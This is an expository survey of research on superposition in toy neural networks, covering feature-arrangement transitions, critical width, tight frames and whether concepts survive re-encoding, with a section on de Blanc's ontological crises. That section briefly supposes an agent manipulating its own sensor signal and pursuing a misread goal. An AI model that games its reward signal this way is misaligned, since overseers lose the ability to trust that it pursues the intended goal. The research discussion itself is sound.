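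Two researchers repeated the experiment and described their results in comments published with the paper. Marius Hobbhahn found similar arrangements with ten times fewer features and lower sparsity. He also found double descent with several other losses and architectures. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his networks left the first at about 100 examples instead of 700 and began to store features at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those sizes, his test losses reached 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences.

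### What sets the switch from examples to features

Jermyn also tested two explanations for when networks start to store features. One is that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, prevents the long directions needed for many examples. If so, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen at a smaller dataset size, but he found no such effect.

The other explanation is that a network can learn a feature only after seeing it several times in different combinations. The switch should then depend on how often each feature appears, which is the number of examples multiplied by the density. Jermyn varied the density and found that the switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times. At a density of 0.001, that takes 10,000 examples, which is between the 5,000 and 20,000 of the two sets of experiments. The rule fitted less well in networks with more hidden dimensions, so other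 factors probably matter too.

Examples and features can also share a polygon. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to store features, and repeated one of them. Two or three copies made no difference. With five copies, the repeated example replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. The network had enough data to learn that feature, but storing the repeated example lowered the training loss more.

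The switch in these experiments changes what a network stores, unlike the switch between the pentagon and the hexagon, which changes how a network arranges its features. Jermyn's plots show a jump in feature dimensionality at the switch, but nobody compared the loss curves of competing arrangements, and the disordered middle range makes a single crossing of those curves unlikely.

### When complexity falls during training

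A network can also go from memorising to generalising within one training run. In grokking, it fits its training examples early but starts to perform well on new ones only after much more training. The later solution may be simpler than the earlier one, a kind of case that the polygon experiments lacked.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* measured the local learning coefficient and the number of features in a network that learned addition modulo 53. The learning coefficient rose, then declined smoothly for the rest of training, but the feature count dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. The paper interprets this as the network replacing a large table of memorised answers with a compact representation of the rule.

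The pattern of falling loss and rising complexity in the polygon experiments is therefore not universal. It is less clear whether grokking also contradicts the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns moves between critical points, and a smooth decline in λ does not identify two such points. But if grokking takes a network directly to a solution with lower loss and lower λ, then under the free energy formula the earlier solution could be more probable at some sample size only because of a difference in the constants.

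*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the approach to a toy agent that learns by reward, and compares its training to the transitions described by Chen and colleagues. The agent's regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible, stayed on plateaus separated by rapid changes. During the first plateau, the estimated learning coefficient was about 28, with a spread of about 6 across 25 runs. This result supports using the coefficient to mark training stages outside the polygon model, but it does not test whether each change has a counterpart in the posterior.

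*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats training as an idealised Bayesian process and predicts that an individual example's influence on the model's behaviour varies during training and peaks at the transitions between stages. If influence stayed constant or changed steadily through a transition, it would be evidence against the Bayesian account, so the prediction can be used to test that account without relying on λ rising.

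*Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the dynamics of gradient descent relate to the purely Bayesian theory. It proposes an equation for late training that describes the weights as spreading through a fractal landscape. This equation may help explain how long a network stays near a pentagon, but the octahedron run and most of the transitions between squares happened on the way to such a final shape.

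## What happens to the shapes in wide models

A pentagon or an octahedron is easy to recognise because it contains few features. A network with thousands of features could in principle hold hundreds of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces. But when the features are very sparse, wide networks spread them over directions that look almost random, and the number of features they store grows smoothly with the width of the hidden layer.

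### Ten thousand identical features

Guo and colleagues trained the usual ReLU network on 10,000 independent features with equal importance and density. They trained a separate network for each number of hidden dimensions m, which they call the width. In their main experiment, an average of E = 50 features were active on each input, a density of 0.5%. Active features took values between 0 and 2. Every training step used fresh inputs, so the networks could not memorise a fixed set of examples.

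In narrow networks, some features had directions with a length of about 1, while the others had a length of almost 0. The biases split into the same two groups. Nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another, so the random starting weights presumably determine which ones the network drops. Wider networks stored more features, and from a width of about 350, all 10,000 had directions of nearly equal length. Guo and colleagues call the two cases partial and full representation, and the width that separates them the critical width, m*.

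To count the stored features they used the participation ratio,

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

If k directions have the same length s and the rest have length zero, the numerator is k²s⁴ and the denominator is ks⁴, so the participation ratio r equals k. Elhage and colleagues counted features by adding up the squared lengths, but that sum grows when the directions get longer. The participation ratio depends only on how evenly the squared lengths are spread.

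Even in the partial phase, r was always greater than m, so the stored features were in superposition. The number of stored features per dimension peaked near the critical width at about 29 (10,000 features in 350 dimensions), compared with two in a network made of digons.

### The balance that sets the critical width

Dropping a feature costs roughly its variance, whatever the width. Storing it costs interference, which falls as the width grows. To compare the two, Guo and colleagues treated the interference on each stored feature as random noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Its variance is the product of three numbers: how many stored features are active, their mean squared value, and the mean squared overlap between directions. For r directions of length 1, the last of these is at least

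(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

When r is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m, which is also the value for random directions.

A negative bias has to keep this noise out of the thousands of inactive outputs. For very sparse inputs, the best threshold is about √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations of the noise. The threshold also distorts the outputs of active features, and this distortion eventually accounts for most of the loss.

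Let ρ = r/n be the fraction of features that the network stores. For values between 0 and 2, the average loss per feature is approximately

L = (a/m) ρ² + c (1 − ρ), with a = (2/3)(E²/n) log(n/E) and c = (4/3)(E/n)

The first term is the loss from interference. It grows with the square of ρ because each additional stored feature suffers interference and also causes it in all the others. The second term comes from the dropped features. The loss is lowest at

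ρ = m / (E log(n/E))

until this fraction reaches 1, which happens at the critical width

m* = E log(n/E)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula predicts a critical width of 265, somewhat below the observed 350. At half the predicted width, a feature in a fully stored set already adds no more to the loss than a dropped one. The critical width is twice as large because each extra feature also interferes with the rest.

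Experiments support the formula's dependence on E and n better than its constant factor. Dividing the width by E log(n/E) brought the transitions for different values of E to about the same point. But the general version of the formula predicts that the critical width shrinks to zero as the values of active features become more alike, whereas in the experiments it grew. If all active values are equal, longer directions can undo the distortion from the bias, which removes the only term that the formula keeps. Solving the approximation numerically gives the correct trend.

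The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Recovering a signal with E nonzero entries takes on the order of E log(n/E) random measurements. The usual decoder solves an optimisation problem for each signal, while the toy model applies one fixed threshold to each output.

### Why the transition is continuous

In the two-feature model, the digon and the dropped feature are separate solutions whose loss curves cross. Here the approximate loss has a single minimum in ρ, which moves towards 1 as the network widens, reaches 1 at the critical width and stays there.

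Substituting the best ρ gives a minimum loss of c − c²m/(4a) below the critical width m* and a/m above it. At m*, the two expressions have the same value, c/2, and the same slope, but different curvatures. The transition is therefore second-order by Ziyin and Ueda's definition, at least within the approximation.

A single feature's vector can still have almost zero length in one network and full length in another of slightly different width. The total changes smoothly because each feature is only one of 10,000. The fraction of stored features also hardly varied across ten random seeds.

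Far below the critical width, the loss is close to c, so it is proportional to E and depends only weakly on the width. Far above the critical width, the loss is a/m, so doubling the width halves the loss and doubling E nearly quadruples it. With 50 active features, the predicted loss is at most 0.0067 in a very narrow network and about 0.0009 at a width of 1,000. The trained networks followed both laws, though their loss in the full phase was slightly lower than predicted.

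### Unequal frequencies

Real features differ in how often they occur. Guo and colleagues made the density of the i-th most frequent feature proportional to i^(−ε), while keeping the average number of active features fixed. A larger ε makes the frequencies more unequal.

More inequality between feature frequencies raised the critical width and lowered the loss. The network stores rare features last, because dropping them raises the loss least, so it needs more width before it stores every feature. Once it does, frequent features take up more than an equal share of the hidden space, as measured by their leverage. They receive less interference and need less filtering, so their biases are closer to zero and their direction vectors are shorter.

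The two phases are distinct only when feature frequencies are moderately unequal. When the power-law exponent of the frequencies is well above 1, the lengths vary continuously with feature frequency even in narrow networks, and no gap separates stored features from dropped ones. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with an exponent near 1. If the features of language are similarly distributed, they are near the edge of the range where the transition exists.

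The critical width also rises when the number of active features varies more from input to input. Guo and colleagues tested this only with correlations that treat all features alike, so the result does not cover groups such as the months.

### Directions that look random

In *The Persian Rug* (2024), Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger had earlier solved a version of the model with many equal features. Their network uses separate matrices for storing and reading out features, and the product of these matrices takes the place of the Gram matrix. In a network with 512 features at a density of 4.5%, the diagonal entries of this product were all close to 1.29 and the biases close to −0.18, each with a spread of only 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero.

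The uniformity increased as the team raised the number of features from 128 to 8,192. Each feature received nearly the same total interference, and no small group of features supplied most of it, whereas in a digon one partner causes all of it.

A sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately Gaussian, so only its mean and variance matter. The bias can absorb the mean. The loss then depends on three numbers: the common diagonal entry, the common bias and the variance of the interference, σ². Training can choose the first two freely. With the diagonal scaled to 1, the third cannot go below

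σ² = (n/m − 1)(p/3 − p²/4)

The second factor is the variance of a single feature whose values lie between 0 and 1. The minimum occurs when the product matrix is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, which means the feature directions form a tight frame.

To test whether anything else matters, Cowsik and colleagues built a set of weights by hand. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular, and kept m of its rows. They then scaled each column and used it as a feature direction. A plot of the overlaps between these directions shows an intricate repeating pattern, unlike anything in the trained weights. After the team tuned the diagonal entry and the bias, the hand-built weights had essentially the same loss as trained networks.

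In a wide network, the individual overlaps between features hardly affect the loss, unlike the angles in a pentagon. Many arrangements are therefore about equally good, and they differ by more than a rotation or a relabelling of the features.

In an even simpler network, Guo and colleagues froze the directions at their random starting values and trained only one common length and one common bias. All the directions had the same length, so the network had no partial phase, but its loss changed with width much as a fully trained network's did.

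Training still improves on random directions in two ways. In networks with all lengths held equal but directions free, the variance of the overlaps reached its theoretical minimum, so the directions formed nearly a tight frame. The interference also became lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian distribution. This asymmetry is a weak form of the preference for negative overlaps that produces digons, and it faded as the number of features per dimension grew.

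Cowsik and colleagues found that the diagonal entries became uniform at every density and width ratio they plotted. This conflicts with the partial representation, in which the entries for dropped features are near zero. The separate readout matrix may explain the difference, or their grid may have had few points deep in the partial phase. Training both versions at the same narrow widths would settle the question.

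### Many arrangements allow recovery

The August 2026 paper *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* studies which directions allow a ReLU readout to identify the active features, rather than which directions training finds. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and recovery succeeds if the output is positive for exactly the active features.

For directions of length 1 and a suitable bias, the value that enters the ReLU for feature i is

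(xᵢ − 1/2) + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)(xⱼ − p), with the sum running over all j other than i

The readout is correct if the sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2. When features are active at random, the sum's many independent terms tend to cancel. The paper proves that recovery succeeds with high probability if the directions are nearly a tight frame, no single overlap is large, and the number of active features is at most of order m/log n, so the directions need not form any particular shape.

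The theorem's constants are too conservative to locate the transition in trained networks. With 50 of 10,000 features active, it requires at least 5,800 dimensions for a 99% chance that every output is right, even if the overlaps are negligible. Guo and colleagues' networks stored all the features at widths of about 350 and above, but small mistakes that add little to squared error count as failures under the theorem's criterion.

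A guarantee for every input with k active features is harder to get, because an unlucky combination can make the interference add up. For random Gaussian directions, with 90% probability, the largest k that can be guaranteed is at most of order √m and at least of order √(m/log n). The paper finds the exact value for equiangular tight frames, in which all overlaps have the same size. If n is greater than m + 1, the largest k is ⌊⌈√(m(n − 1)/(n − m))⌉/2⌋. This gives k = 3 for 50 features in 25 dimensions, although the paper shows the same frame correctly recovering one input with six active features.

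Shi and colleagues describe a matching limit for purely linear readouts. For one linear map to work on every input with k active features, the width must grow almost as fast as k².

Digons do badly by the worst-case standard, though their average loss can be very low. However many digons a layer contains, the guarantee covers only one active feature, because two active features might be partners and cancel each other out.

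Borobia and colleagues warn that the tight-frame condition does not guarantee recovery, even though it keeps average interference low. They prove that the best linear readout reaches the minimum interference whenever all features have equal leverage, and random directions nearly reach this minimum. A layer that repeats the same m perpendicular directions several times meets the condition perfectly, but no readout could distinguish two features that share a direction. The theorem therefore also requires every overlap to be small.

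Training does not always bring a network near the minimum either. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks on one family of tasks. Those trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, while those trained on the fourth power of the error had 1.0002 times the minimum. A high ratio means that some features have very little leverage, as the dropped features of a partial representation would. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so it more strongly favours storing every feature.

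### Which regime a network is in

The nearly random picture can be reconciled with the nearly full use of capacity that Ivanov and colleagues found in networks of 1,024 features. Full capacity implies exact tight frames, but one tight frame can hold all the features of a layer, so the two pictures differ only in how many other features interfere with each feature.

Average interference doesn't determine which shape a model learns. In any tight frame of n unit vectors in m dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to n/m − 1, whether the overlap is with one other feature or spread over thousands. The shape depends on how the ReLU affects the interference, which depends on the number of features per dimension and on their density.

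With exactly two features per dimension, digons should have the lowest loss at any width. For feature values between 0 and 1, their loss per feature is p²/6, where p is the feature density. The Gaussian formula for one large frame gives about (p²/6) log(1/p), which is more than five times as high at a density of 0.5%. Digons do better because all their interference is negative. Adding dimensions alone would therefore not make the shapes disappear.

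Digons lose this advantage when features far outnumber dimensions. A network can then keep the digons and drop the remaining features, or spread many more features over the whole space and accept some positive interference. Sparsity favours spreading, for the same reason that it favours sharing in small networks. By the formulas above, the change from digons to spreading happens at a density of very roughly 10%. But the Gaussian approximation is poor at such densities, and shapes such as the pentagon also compete there.

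The experiments fit this division. Ivanov and colleagues tested 50 sparsity levels, 45 of which had a density of at least 10%, with more than 100 of the 1,024 features active on an average input. At the sparse end of their range, where more directions spread over several eigenspaces, about ten features were active per input. Guo and colleagues' main experiment used sparser inputs than any of these.

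The number of active features matters separately from the density. The Gaussian approximation holds only when each feature's interference is the sum of many small contributions. If only one or two features are active at a time, as in the small polygons, the exact angle between two directions can determine the error, even at the same density.

The boundary between these shapes and the nearly random arrangement has not been mapped. Guo and colleagues measured lengths, average overlaps and the distribution of interference, but they did not look for small groups of features in perpendicular subspaces. It is also unclear whether gradient descent would find thousands of digons from a random start, even where they have the lowest loss. Varying the density at a fixed, large number of features, and searching for such groups at each step, would show whether the shapes disappear gradually or at a threshold.

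## Whether a concept keeps its encoding when the arrangement changes

When a pentagon replaces a square, four features get new directions and a fifth gets a direction for the first time. The four are still the same features, because feature i is coordinate i of the input whatever the network does with it. Whether the network still represents them is less clear and depends on what reads the hidden layer.

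### Three tests of "still represented"

A feature could pass any of three tests after a change of arrangement:

- The network's own readout recovers it, so output i stays close to xᵢ.
- A newly fitted readout recovers it. To find out, someone records the changed network's hidden layer on many inputs and fits new directions and thresholds.
- A frozen readout recovers it, meaning one that someone fitted before the change and hasn't updated.

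A network's hidden layer can encode a feature even when the output for that feature is always zero. Some corners of the squares that Chen and colleagues studied always gave an output of zero, but their directions could still have some length. With a length of 0.8 and a bias of −1, for example, the output is ReLU(0.64x − 1), which is zero for every x up to 1. But the hidden layer holds 0.8x along that direction, so when no other feature is active, a new readout can recover the feature exactly. If training later raises the bias enough, the network starts to output a feature that its hidden layer already encoded.

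Fitting a new readout is therefore the most lenient test, and how lenient depends on the kind of readout. Shi and colleagues distinguish a feature that some decoder can predict better than chance from one that a stated class of decoders can recover to a stated accuracy. They also describe a proof that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of on-or-off inputs from suitable random one-layer networks. Those networks were never trained to use the ANDs, so a successful readout doesn't show that a network uses the recovered feature.

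A frozen readout can fail while the network works normally. Comparing it with a refitted one helps to explain why. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes this comparison with probes, which are small classifiers fitted to a network's hidden layer. If a retrained probe succeeds, the encoding has moved, but if it fails too, the information is probably gone.

### Rotation and changes of shape

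Rotating the whole hidden space leaves the toy model's outputs unchanged, but a frozen readout doesn't rotate with it. Suppose someone fits one readout per feature to a square whose four directions have length 1. If the square then turns by 45°, each fully active feature gives 0.71 in two of the frozen readouts. If it turns by 90° instead, each feature gives 1 in its neighbour's readout and 0 in its own.

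Two separately trained networks can differ by any rotation, so a fair comparison requires first rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. This correction matters less within a single run, because rotating the whole space doesn't change the loss and the gradient therefore contains no overall rotation. In two dimensions, a small step of plain gradient descent turns some directions clockwise and others anticlockwise, and these turns cancel when weighted by each direction's squared length. Some rotation can still build up over many steps, and the turns need not cancel under optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately.

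The toy model's outputs do depend on angles, lengths and thresholds. The angles matter because the same matrix W writes to the hidden layer and reads from it. If the readout had its own matrix V, the outputs would depend on VᵀW. Any invertible linear map could then stretch or shear the hidden space without affecting the outputs, if V changed to compensate. Elhage and colleagues make this point about word embeddings. So in a network with a separate readout, new angles between feature directions don't by themselves show that the outputs have changed.

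### From a square to a pentagon

The figures in this example were calculated from the lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues derived for inputs with one active feature, rather than measured in an experiment.

In the square, every direction has length 1 and every bias is zero, so the network outputs a single active feature exactly. In the pentagon, the length is 1.170 and the bias is −0.282. For a fully active feature, the network's own readout gives

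1.170² − 0.282 = 1.370 − 0.282 = 1.09

Each of the two neighbouring features is 72° away and receives a false signal of

1.370 × cos 72° − 0.282 = 0.423 − 0.282 = 0.14

The other two features overlap negatively with the active one, so their outputs are zero. The active feature's output is also zero until its value exceeds 0.282/1.370 = 0.21. The network still recovers the four old features, but less precisely than before, and it now outputs zero for them when they are weak.

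Suppose we apply the square's frozen readout, which has no biases, to the pentagon. Its directions for the old features A, B, C and D are 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Suppose also that the old features stay in the same order around the circle and the new feature, E, goes between D and A. With the pentagon rotated for the best fit, E is at 0°, A at 72°, B at 144°, C at 216° and D at 288°. A and D have each moved 27° and B and C have each moved 9°, with the two features in each pair moving in opposite directions.

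A frozen readout outputs the length of a feature's direction times the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if that is negative:

- A in its own readout: 1.170 × cos 27° = 1.04
- B in its own readout: 1.170 × cos 9° = 1.16
- A in B's readout: 1.170 × cos 63° = 0.53
- B in C's readout: 1.170 × cos 81° = 0.18
- E in the readouts of A and D: 1.170 × cos 45° = 0.83

The remaining values follow by symmetry.

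| Fully active feature | Readout A | Readout B | Readout C | Readout D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.04 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.18 | 1.16 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| E | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The frozen readout still detects every old feature, because the cosine of a moderate angle is close to 1 and the directions have become longer. Its main fault is false alarms. If a feature counts as present when its output exceeds 0.5, the readout reports both A and D whenever E is above 0.60, even if neither is present. A test that used only inputs containing one of the four old features would miss this fault.

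Readouts of larger networks can also keep working without retraining after a rotation of this size. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests stayed nearly as accurate in successor models, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

The next table shows the share of an old feature's variance that each readout explains when exactly one of the five features is active on each input.

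| Readout | In the square | In the pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own | 100% | 94% |
| Best new linear readout | 59% | 47% |
| Best new readout of any kind | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted to the square and frozen | 100% | 19% for A and D, 60% for B and C |

A new readout with no restriction on its form can recover every feature's value, because each input puts the hidden layer on one of five lines that start at the origin. The line identifies the active feature, and the distance along it gives the value. On these inputs, the pentagon loses no information about the old features, even though the network's own readout misses their weak activations.

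The drop from 59% to 47% shows how a refitted linear probe could be misleading. A feature's capacity, or dimensionality, falls from 1/2 in the square to 2/5 in the pentagon. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) call a feature's capacity its inherent readability and argue that later layers cannot recover lost capacity. Their argument holds for linear readouts, but a nonlinear readout can still recover sparse features completely.

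No rotation or other invertible linear map of the hidden space can fully repair the frozen readout. An invertible map cannot send E's direction to zero, and every nonzero direction in the plane has a positive overlap with at least one of the four frozen directions. E would therefore always cause a false positive in the readout of at least one old feature. Repairing the readout requires new directions and thresholds for the individual features. The drift in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* was easier to correct, because one linear map plus a constant shift restored the probes in all nine cases.

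The reverse change, in which the network drops a feature that has become too rare, can leave that feature's old readout responding only to other features. Suppose someone fitted a readout to the pentagon above, including its biases, and applied it to the square. A fully active A would give 1.04 − 0.28 = 0.76 in its own readout, and B would give 0.87. The readout for the dropped feature E would output 0.83 − 0.28 = 0.55 whenever A or D was fully active. When only E was active, the hidden layer would be zero and so would the output.

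### What each transition does to the concepts

The transitions in earlier sections differ in whether the network keeps, gains, drops or merges concepts.

| Transition | What changes | What happens to the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| A feature leaves its digon, and its old partner pairs with a third feature | Importance | All three kept, with new partners |
| A circle of months becomes digons | Width of the hidden layer | All kept, with new partners and better recovery |
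| A square becomes a pentagon | Training time | One gained, four kept at new angles |
| A pentagon becomes a hexagon | Amount of data | One gained, five kept at new angles |
| A digon becomes a single feature | Density | One dropped, one kept |
| A pentagon becomes two digons | Density of one feature | One dropped, four kept at new angles |
| Correlated pairs in a hexagon merge | Density | Each pair's sum kept, its difference lost |
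| Similar directions split apart on the way to an octahedron | Training time | Features in each set become distinct |
| A polygon of examples becomes a polygon of features | Amount of data | Examples dropped, features gained |

The first row shows the simplest case of the same concepts getting a new encoding. Suppose feature R starts opposite P, with Q at right angles to both. Once R becomes the most important of the three, it has its own dimension, and P and Q are opposite each other. In both arrangements, the network's readout recovers each feature exactly when the other two are zero, but the angle between P and Q changes from 90° to 180°.

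A frozen readout therefore gives wrong values here too, even without a new feature. Even after the second arrangement is rotated to fit the first as closely as possible, P has moved by 63° and Q and R by 27° each. The frozen readout gives 0.45 for a fully active P and 0.89 for a fully active Q or R. Q also causes a false signal of 0.45 in R's readout.

Most of the other transitions change both which concepts the network stores and how it encodes some of them, because the remaining features usually have to move when a feature enters or leaves. The early steps of Chen and colleagues' training runs can be an exception, since the network can gain a feature there when a silent corner's bias and length change, without any of the directions having to turn.

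Whether a merger removes a concept depends on how you define the concepts. If fur and ears are two concepts, a network that merges them can no longer represent either one separately. But if the relevant concept is an animal's coat and features taken together, the network may still represent it. Shi and colleagues raise the same issue about tools that extract features from networks. A tool that finds one merged feature may not match the experimenter's list but may still describe the network correctly.

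The features that swapped places during training are harder to classify, because their dimensionalities don't show which features overlapped or how well the network recovered each feature at the moment of a swap.

### Can an encoding change while the concept persists?

The toy results seem to support the view that a network can change how it encodes a concept without losing the concept. One reason is that the data define each feature, whatever direction the network assigns to it. In language models, by contrast, researchers often identify a concept by its direction, so a concept whose direction changed could look like one concept disappearing and another appearing. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. By that definition too, a feature remains the same feature when its direction in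 a smaller network changes.

The other main reason is the jumps within single runs. The data stayed the same while Chen and colleagues' networks moved from a square to a pentagon, so only the encoding and the set of stored features changed. The loss also suggests that the old features survived the move. If the network had stopped storing one of them before it stored the new one, the loss would have risen by about 0.05, which is more than the whole drop from 0.104 to 0.069. Such a rise would be hard to reconcile with the sudden fall that Chen and colleagues describe.

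Most of the phase diagrams don't directly show that a single network can jump from one arrangement to another, because every point on them is a different network. A network whose features form a pentagon after training might keep that arrangement even if one of the features later became rare. The network whose square became a pentagon shows that some jumps happen within a network, but not that changes in sparsity, importance or correlation can cause them.

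A direct test would train a network until it formed a pentagon, then make one feature rarer and continue training. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, where each new task introduced new features. A fixed random network turned lists of known features into signals. A second network learned to encode the signals in a small hidden layer, and a classifier learned to label them. Training on each new task also included some examples from earlier tasks. The researchers found a feature's direction at any point in training by putting that feature alone through the encoder.

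The overlap between feature directions dipped when a new task began, then recovered and kept growing. Features with long directions tended to keep them even when they overlapped heavily with others. Features with short directions and high overlap lost length fastest. A feature can therefore keep a strong encoding while its relations to other features change during a single training run of one network. The evidence is incomplete because a long direction doesn't guarantee that any readout can recover the feature. The researchers also didn't compare the losses of competing arrangements, so the dips may not be phase changes.

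In the toy model, a feature's direction and its readout both come from W, so they turn together and training never has to realign them. This makes it easier for concepts to persist than in a network whose later layers have their own weights. The biases are separate from W, however, and had to move from 0 to −0.28 in the pentagon.

Masip and colleagues studied a toy model that encodes known features as directions in a small hidden layer and has a separate readout for each task. They derived how gradient descent on a second task changes the feature directions and the readouts. Each feature's direction moves along the new task's readout, and that readout moves towards a weighted sum of the feature directions. The old task's readout doesn't change. A feature that is never active in the new task keeps its direction, at least without weight decay. If a feature is active but the new task doesn't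 need it, nothing prevents its encoding from changing.

They then trained the model on five tasks in turn. Forgetting was greatest when all features were active in every task but each task needed only its own features. Features lost length and overlapped more, and the old readouts no longer matched them. More readouts per task made this worse. Masip and colleagues conclude that refitting a readout restores a feature if the feature has kept its capacity, but may not be enough when features share dimensions and new tasks disrupt their arrangement.

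Masip and colleagues also ran a small test on images. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on five pairs of image classes in turn. They estimated its features with a tool that learns one shared set of features for several versions of a network, then built a new classifier for each old task from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, which suggests that the encodings had mostly faded, not just changed direction. The team calls the result preliminary.

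Continued training on old tasks can let separate readouts adapt when the encoding changes. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026), image networks and recurrent networks kept their earlier skills when training mixed in old examples, although their hidden-layer responses to a fixed set of inputs drifted steadily. When Si and Qin held an old representation in place, drift decreased but the networks learned later tasks less well. Old abilities can therefore survive a change of encoding without shared weights.

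**Changes in what the network stores.** Going from a square to a pentagon changes what the network stores as well as how it encodes it, because adding a fifth feature moves the other four. Those four features persist, but less completely. The network recovers 94% of their variance instead of all of it, and recovers nothing when a feature's value is below 0.21. For a concept that matters mainly when it is faint, that could amount to losing it.

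The importance example avoids this problem because the same three features stay stored throughout, but its evidence comes from separate networks. None of the transitions above combines a single run, a separate readout, an unchanged set of stored features and a demonstrated crossing of loss curves. The toy results show that a concept can stay stored when its encoding jumps, but not how often this would happen in a network without shared weights.

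Whether a concept persists also depends on whether it includes its relations to other concepts or only what a readout can recover. January's direction was close to February's in a narrow network but could be perpendicular to it in a wider one. If a later layer treats similar directions in similar ways, what it learns about January would carry over to February only in the narrow network. Someone who counts that similarity as part of the concept of January could reasonably say that the concept has changed.

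### Goals and ontological crises

A frozen readout is especially risky if a goal depends on it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a more general version of this problem. An agent's goal assigns a value to each state in its model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may have no definite meaning in the new model, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

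For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent then has to work out what its goal refers to before it can plan.

One way around the problem is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about the world, not a signal. The agent might also learn to manipulate the signal.

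De Blanc instead translates the goal. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to states of the old one, then the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). If the map is uncertain, it assigns probabilities to several old states, and the new value is the average of their values, weighted by probability. The method finds φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, choosing both so that each model can be used to reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions of what happens after each action and what the agent observes.

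De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten searches, the method matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and matched the middle location to each of the old middle locations with probability about half. The translated goal assigns 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as one would hope.

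De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it requires too much computation for large models.

In the toy model, an agent could pursue the wrong thing even though the concept behind its goal survives. Suppose an agent wants to make feature A as large as possible and keeps measuring A with the readout from the square after the arrangement changes to a pentagon. A fully active A then scores 1.04, E alone scores 0.83, and both together score 1.87. The agent would have a reason to increase E, which has nothing to do with its goal. This is milder than an ontological crisis because the correct translation exists, and the agent could use it by measuring A with the network's current readout.

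A merger is closer to de Blanc's problem. Suppose the goal is to make one feature of a correlated pair larger than the other. Once the network has merged them, its hidden layer contains only their sum. Whatever the sum is, each feature is equally likely to be the larger one, so the translated goal has a value of 1/2 in every state where the pair is active. The goal is still defined, but it no longer ranks those states.

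The toy model cannot show what happens when an agent adopts new concepts for describing the world. It has no actions, goals or predictions about the future. Its list of possible features also never changes, because the experimenters fix it and the loss is always defined over it. Training can only change which of those features the network stores and how it arranges them, whereas the move to quantum physics changes the list itself.

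The pentagon also shows why a translation needs information from outside the two models. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on the labels of their states. But in a regular pentagon of equal features, ten relabellings preserve every length and angle, so the structure alone cannot show which feature is A. Inputs with known features resolve this ambiguity in the toy model, as the agent's view of the two ends does in the corridor.

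## What has been measured in larger networks

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers estimate them from activations, the vectors of numbers in the hidden layers. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and they count each direction in that list as one feature.

To follow a feature through training, researchers also have to find it in each checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. They can train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint and match features that respond to the same text. Alternatively, they can train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that processes several checkpoints at once and gives each feature one activity shared across checkpoints but a separate direction in each.

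### Directions that turn during training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two open language models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The crosscoder rebuilds the activation of checkpoint t on input x as

aₜ(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,ₜ + bₜ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i, which is the same for all checkpoints apart from a threshold that removes weak activity. The vector dᵢ,ₜ is the feature's direction in checkpoint t, and its length measures how strongly that checkpoint encodes the feature. To check this, Ge and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each feature in a smaller crosscoder. Probe error was lower at checkpoints where dᵢ,ₜ was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

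Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their directions before that step were almost perpendicular to their directions after it, which in a space of 768 dimensions means the earlier and later directions were practically unrelated. After step 1,000 the directions turned gradually, and at the end of training they were still noticeably similar to those just after that step.

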